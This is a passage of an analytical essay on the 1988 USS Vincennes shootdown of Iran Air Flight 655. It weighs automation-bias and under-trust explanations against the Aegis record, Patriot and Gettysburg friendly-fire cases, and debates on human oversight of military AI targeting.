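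That report also describes some behavior that looks like management. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft's lack of radar emissions did not fit an attacking fighter, and an officer suggested that it might be commercial. Still, nobody followed up the suggestion, as Rochlin's argument would predict.

His claim that the shootdown might not have happened without Aegis could be true simply because a ship without Aegis might not have detected the airliner. The Elmer Montgomery, a frigate without Aegis, fought the same boats beside the Vincennes and never picked up the airliner on radar. It would have missed an attacking aircraft too. Other American ships in the Gulf had also come close to firing on civil aircraft, and presumably not all of them had Aegis.

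Rochlin also suggested that Aegis changed how the crew felt. The Vincennes was so expensive and important to air defense that its captain may have felt more vulnerable than the captain of a simpler ship. Carlson, the captain of the Sides, guessed at almost the opposite motive in his 1989 letter to *Proceedings*. According to the Los Angeles Times, he thought the crew felt a need to prove what Aegis could do and were eager to do so. Neither man could offer much evidence of what the crew felt.

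### What the Sides can show

Rochlin's main evidence that a simpler system could do better was the Sides. He wrote that its low-technology system had correctly identified the aircraft "in precisely the same circumstances" in which the Vincennes's high-technology system had failed to do so.

The Sides was in quite different circumstances from the Vincennes, since it was neither fighting boats nor in the aircraft's path. The two ships were also connected by a data link, which, according to the U.S. Naval Institute case study, gave Carlson virtually the same picture that Rogers had on his large screens.

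Carlson also never identified the aircraft as an airliner before the Vincennes fired. He accepted the Vincennes's label of F-14 but decided that the aircraft was not a threat. Fogarty recorded some of his reasons. By his later account, Carlson also pointed out to his tactical action officer that the aircraft was climbing, slow and well within range of his missiles. He had ordered his crew to aim a fire-control radar at it, which in his experience made Iranian military aircraft turn for home, but it had kept coming. The Vincennes's crew tried the same test too late for the result to inform Rogers.

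Some of Carlson's crew worked out from the IFF code that the aircraft was commercial. One remembered reporting this with a colleague to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Fogarty's timeline puts their evaluation at 0651Z, about three minutes before the launch. The U.S. Naval Institute case study puts the identification at almost the moment the Vincennes fired, and Carlson did not learn of it until minutes after the airliner had fallen into the sea. If Fogarty's time is right, the Sides had a communication failure much like the one on the Vincennes. The difference was that nobody persuaded Carlson the aircraft was diving, and its climb was the first reason he gave for dismissing it. This is better evidence that altitude mattered than that simple equipment is superior.

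Another part of Carlson's account supports Rochlin more strongly than the comparison does. Carlson was astonished to hear that Rogers intended to shoot, and went back over his own reasoning. Then he remembered that Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team aboard, and thought, "He must know something I don't know." He did not challenge the decision, and later took some responsibility for that. Fogarty also listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons that Less, the task force commander, agreed to the engagement. Carlson and Less may also have been deferring to Rogers himself, but the ship's reputation seems to have weakened two outside checks on what its crew believed.

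### Psychologists and new displays

On 6 October 1988, five psychologists testified to the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. Roberts points out that they worked from the Fogarty report and its endorsements. Unlike the medical team that had met the crew, they thought that predictable failings of judgment under intense stress, made worse by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown.

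Squires reported some of their reasoning in *Peril for Pilots*. Richard Pew warned against adding too much automation where a person has to stay in control. He said operators might rely too heavily on the computer, or receive so much information that they ignored much of it. He also said that people make more errors when they have to switch tasks before finishing the first, as the Vincennes's officers had to do between the boats and the aircraft. Robert Helmreich thought that a crew with more training under stress might have stopped to check each link in the chain of information. Richard Nisbett told the committee that people under stress may treat other people's judgments as fact.

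Nisbett's point fits the descent reports best, because the adviser passed them on to Rogers as fact without checking his own console. That was a problem of communication and training, although a display that made checking easier would have helped.

The psychologists also complained that federal agencies had not supported enough research on decisions under stress. Rochlin wrote in 1990 that neither Congress nor the Navy seemed inclined to pursue the psychologists' wider concern about technology. But the Navy did pursue it through Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program it started in response to the shootdown. TADMUS researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated the consoles in an Aegis combat information center.

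Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first ran baseline tests with intense scenarios set close to shore during peacekeeping, conditions much like those in the Gulf. They found that the current systems did not serve experienced decision makers well. The team then designed a prototype around how experts tend to think, either recognizing a situation because it resembles one they already know or looking for the story that best explains the evidence.

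The new displays gathered the data needed for a particular decision in one place, listed possible explanations for a contact's behavior and let officers compare them. Comparing them matters because a display that only helped people recognize familiar patterns could also help them reach the wrong answer faster. On the Vincennes, such a display might have shown "commercial aircraft" beside "F-14", with the climb and the Mode III reply as evidence for an airliner.

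The baseline result makes it harder to treat the Vincennes crew as unusually careless, since other experienced officers also struggled with the Navy's displays. It also supports the claim that the design made errors more likely. But the experiments took place in a laboratory, with scenarios written after everyone knew how the shootdown had ended. They cannot show that a better display would have stopped Rogers, who had less than four minutes to decide and was watching the boats.

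## Whether the case shows too much trust in machines or too little

Better displays help only a crew that relies on them, and later writers disagree about how much this crew relied on theirs. Some cite the shootdown as a case of people deferring to a computer, and others as a case of people ignoring a computer that was right.

### Automation bias and scenario fulfillment

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. People affected by it watch the system less closely, and in severe cases they follow its recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error:

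- In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output, as when an operator approves firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer has classed as a missile.
- In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not alert him, as when a driver misses an obstacle that his car's software did not detect.

Fogarty attributed the reports that Flight 655 was descending to scenario fulfillment, in which a person misreads or ignores a machine's output when it contradicts what he already believes. A person with automation bias would instead change his mind to match the machine. The tactical information coordinator reported a falling altitude while his read-out showed a rising one, so automation bias cannot explain his mistake.

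A person can trust a machine too much and then too little, by forming a belief from its output and keeping that belief despite its later output. The single Mode II reply may have led the coordinator to do this. He kept calling the aircraft an F-14 after his own query returned only Mode III.

### The argument for over-trust

In an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished in March, Jon Lindsay, a scholar of strategic technology and former US Navy intelligence officer, lists the shootdown among old examples of concern about automation bias. His other examples include a computerized bombing program in Vietnam that decoys often misled, and the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He gives the Vincennes one sentence and does not explain what the crew trusted too much.

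Singer (2009), in *In the Loop*, gives a much fuller version. He writes that the crew "trusted what the computer was telling them more" than the hard data, and that none of the 18 people on the command crew was "willing to challenge the computer's wisdom". His argument has three premises:

1. Aegis wrongly presented the airliner as a hostile F-14.
2. The crew accepted this and fired.
3. They did so although other evidence showed that the aircraft was civilian.

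The first premise is completely wrong about altitude, which Aegis had right throughout, and mostly wrong about the identification. People labeled the airliner "assumed enemy" and, a few minutes later, "F-14", although Singer writes that the computer gave it an icon that made it look like an F-14, and hence an "Assumed Enemy". The stray Mode II reply is the best candidate for misleading machine output, but the identification supervisor, not Aegis, attached it to the airliner.

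The second premise is wrong about the descent, because the crew acted on a dive that Aegis never showed. Singer also says that people in the loop had only a veto, which they were unwilling to use. But a veto stops something that would otherwise happen, and the Vincennes could not launch its missiles until the operators had completed several steps by hand.

On the third premise, the crew did have contrary evidence, but most of it came from Aegis. The consoles showed the climb and the Mode III replies, so a crew that overlooked them was overlooking the computer's own data. Singer's contrast between the hard data and the computer therefore does not hold. At least one officer also challenged the identification by calling out "possible COMAIR".

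Singer adds that the Vincennes could fire without asking senior officers only because the Navy had such confidence in Aegis. The US Department of Defense's published findings do not support this. The rules of engagement let any on-scene commander declare a force hostile when he had to defend himself immediately and had no time to consult. Rogers did consult Rear Admiral Less, who agreed.

Rogers's account of track number 4474 describes a possible error of omission. If he was counting on Aegis to keep the airliner's number constant or announce a change, he relied on it too much. But the mix-up is a doubtful explanation for the reports that the airliner was descending, so it gives only limited support to the argument that the case shows too much trust in machines.

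### How a typed guess gained authority

A weaker version of the over-trust argument holds up better. In this version, the crew gave a colleague's guess more authority than it deserved once it was in the computer, rather than following a mistake the computer had made.

General Crist wrote in his endorsement that after the identification supervisor announced Mode II, the crew entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14, "thus forming a positive, authoritative identification". On the wall display that Rogers and his adviser saw, the aircraft's position, course and speed came from sensors, but a crewman had entered the label after hearing another man's report. Fogarty describes nothing on the display that would have shown who typed a label or on what evidence.

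The label's effect is hard to separate from that of the spoken report. Many of the crew remembered hearing "F-14" over the voice circuits or across the room, and they might have believed it without seeing the label on the wall. Unlike the spoken report, though, the label would stay in view until someone changed it, and nobody did after the second query returned only Mode III.

At 0651Z the Vincennes's tactical information coordinator also told the aircraft carrier Forrestal, in the Gulf of Oman, that track 4131 was an F-14. The carrier answered that it held the track, but this did not confirm what kind of aircraft it was. The Forrestal's own early-warning aircraft never detected the airliner with its sensors, so the carrier was probably looking at a position it had received over the data link.

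Less had even fewer facts to work from. Fogarty lists three things that Less considered before agreeing to the engagement: the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, the Vincennes had reported that it was inbound, and Less had told the ship to warn it. The first two came from the ship that was asking for his approval, and the third was his own instruction. His data link was down, so he had no independent way to check either of the ship's claims in the time available.

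Fogarty judged Less's approval correct given the information Less had and "his confidence in CAPT Rogers and the capabilities of USS VINCENNES". That phrase covers the crew as well as Aegis, so it doesn't show how much of Less's confidence rested on the machine. Confidence in the radar would have been justified, but it was a mistake to extend that confidence to an identification the radar could not make.

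### The argument for under-trust

Kahn and colleagues use the shootdown as the opposite of automation bias, a case in which a bias against the automation caused harm. This argument also has three premises:

1. Aegis displayed the airliner's true altitude and its Mode III reply.
2. The crew gave this information less weight than it deserved and relied on one another instead.
3. Rogers would not have fired if he had relied on Aegis.

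The tapes establish the first premise. But Kahn and colleagues go too far when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis reported a climbing aircraft with a Mode III reply, and a person still had to interpret that information.

The best evidence for the second premise is the air warfare adviser's testimony. He said he "came to the realization that data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers testified that his confidence in the adviser "confirmed to me that the aircraft was, in fact, a threat". Each man relied on the person reporting to him, and neither checked the report against the altitude on a console.

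But a person can trust a display without looking at it. Rogers left the read-outs to his operators because he thought they read them better than he did. The adviser probably assumed that the men calling out altitudes were reading them from their consoles. If so, both men thought they were getting Aegis's data, and their mistake was to trust the people passing it on. Until 0652Z, the crew also used accurate speeds and altitudes from the system in their radio warnings, which suggests that they trusted it.

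The answer depends partly on what under-trust means. The adviser under-trusted Aegis in the last half-minute if the term means relying on a machine less than its reliability warrants, but if it means doubting the machine, there is almost no evidence that he did.

Kahn and colleagues trace the supposed bias to the Navy's preference for human decisions. They note that several sailors take part in identifying a track even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and they quote a training manual warning that IFF equipment may be faulty. The staffing fits what happened on the Vincennes. The manual is weaker evidence and doesn't show that anyone had taught this crew to doubt an altitude on a screen. It dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, and the quoted passage concerns aircraft that give no IFF reply, whereas Flight 655 replied throughout.

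The third premise is stronger than what Fogarty wrote, which was only that Rogers might not have fired. Relying on the system alone is also a strange condition to set for a captain in battle, because it would have excluded the intelligence warnings about F-14s and the aircraft's silence on the radio, which a careful captain would want to consider.

Correct data would not have ruled out an F-14. Crowe wrote that the sensors had given no clear indication that the aircraft was not one, and Fogarty's findings mostly support him. An Iranian F-14 could use Mode III and fly with its radar off. Airbuses normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14s flew at about 250 knots when climbing to their patrol stations and at 350 to 400 on patrol. A steady climb at 380 knots therefore fit an Airbus somewhat better than an F-14, but did not prove it was one. But correct altitude reports would have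 shown no dive, and Rogers might then have waited longer.

### The Patriot and the Gettysburg

The standard example of over-trust is the Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defense system, which can track and engage targets much as Aegis does. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. Singer says it had classified them as Iraqi rockets.

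Kahn and colleagues write that the Army had encouraged Patriot operators to defer to the system. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, its training emphasized rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was running only in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to confirm the engagement and did, although the system had misidentified the track. Following a machine's mistake in this way is an error of commission. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the reports that the aircraft was descending contradicted correct Aegis data.

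On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi drone and missile attack in the Red Sea, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

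This time the equipment was faulty. The ship had repeatedly lost Link 16, the network that shares positions among ships and aircraft, and its IFF system had failed intermittently. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Navy's investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

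That looks like over-trust of the omission kind. The lack of a friendly reply is some evidence that an aircraft is not friendly if IFF is working, but means very little if IFF has failed. The Gettysburg's crew seem to have treated the lack of a reply as evidence even though the system was broken.

But trust in equipment was only part of the problem. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where people did not press their doubts hard enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. TWZ also reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The failure to press doubts is the closest parallel with the Vincennes, where one officer suggested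 the contact might be a commercial aircraft and nobody followed it up.

The Navy judged the two captains differently. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found the Gettysburg captain's decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. Crowe had written that, given what was in Rogers's mind, "there was no other prudent or responsible course". The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision against all the information available to the captain. Rogers would be harder to defend by that standard, because the airliner's true altitude was on a console a few feet away.

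### The case in arguments about military AI

Writers now cite the Vincennes in arguments about AI decision support, software that helps people interpret intelligence and choose targets. Many of these arguments are about keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action before it happens.

Lindsay wrote his article during the American war with Iran in 2026, in which the US military used Anthropic's model Claude with Palantir's Maven system to help planners select and prioritize targets. He argues that such systems succeed or fail mainly because of the organizations using them, and that AI makes human judgment more important. The Vincennes case fits his first claim better than it fits automation bias, under which he lists it. The standing order on labels, the adviser's overload and the unchecked descent reports were all organizational failures. His second claim needs qualifying,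 because human judgment on the Vincennes produced both the false identification and the false reports of descent.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, draws nearly the opposite lesson. It suggests that Aegis might have classed Flight 655 as friendly if the Vincennes had been in automatic mode. It says other systems in the task force did so automatically. But on the Sides it was crewmen who recognized an airliner from its IFF code, and their captain still accepted the F-14 label.

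An automatic mode also applies rules written by people. A computer following the standing order on flights out of Iran would have labelled the airliner hostile too, and done so faster. Better rules might have combined the climb, the airway and the Mode III reply into a warning that the aircraft was probably civilian. A human crew could have used the same warning, so this is an argument for better rules. The article still calls for a human check in every mode.

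The record gives much firmer support to a narrower claim, that human approval alone is not a reliable safeguard. Kahn and colleagues draw this conclusion from both the Vincennes and the Patriot. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that in September 2026 witnesses made a similar point to Congress about AI-enabled targeting. In the Vincennes case, Rogers and Less both had to approve, and neither approval stopped the mistake. Less's approval was an especially weak safeguard because he could not check what he was approving.

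In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew, a researcher at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, turns this into a requirement for designers. He compares a commander to the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols without understanding any of them. Hew argues that a command system undermines a commander's moral agency if it makes him process information in this way or prevents him from finding out whether the information is true.

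The second condition fits Rogers only in part. He could not confirm the type of aircraft, since no American fighter was close enough to look at it. He could have confirmed its altitude, and nothing in Aegis prevented him from doing so. The first condition is harder to apply, because Rogers noticed that the missing radar emissions did not fit an attack and held his fire as a result.

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the trouble starts before a system enters service, because the military often leaves software to contractors and hears from its users only in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. In his view, the development of Aegis and the Patriot set their users up to fail, and military AI will carry the same risk because it is also software. The missing altitude on the wall display fits his argument well. Ding does not deny that people erred, and his explanation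 works whether they trusted the machine too much or too little, since a confusing display can cause either.

The case applies only partly to AI. Aegis measured where the airliner was and left people to decide what it was. An AI system that proposes targets also suggests what an object is, so its users can defer to a wrong judgment in a way that the Vincennes crew could not. The Patriot missile system is a better precedent for that danger. The Vincennes case is more useful for understanding what happens after someone identifies an object, when other people see the label without the evidence behind it.
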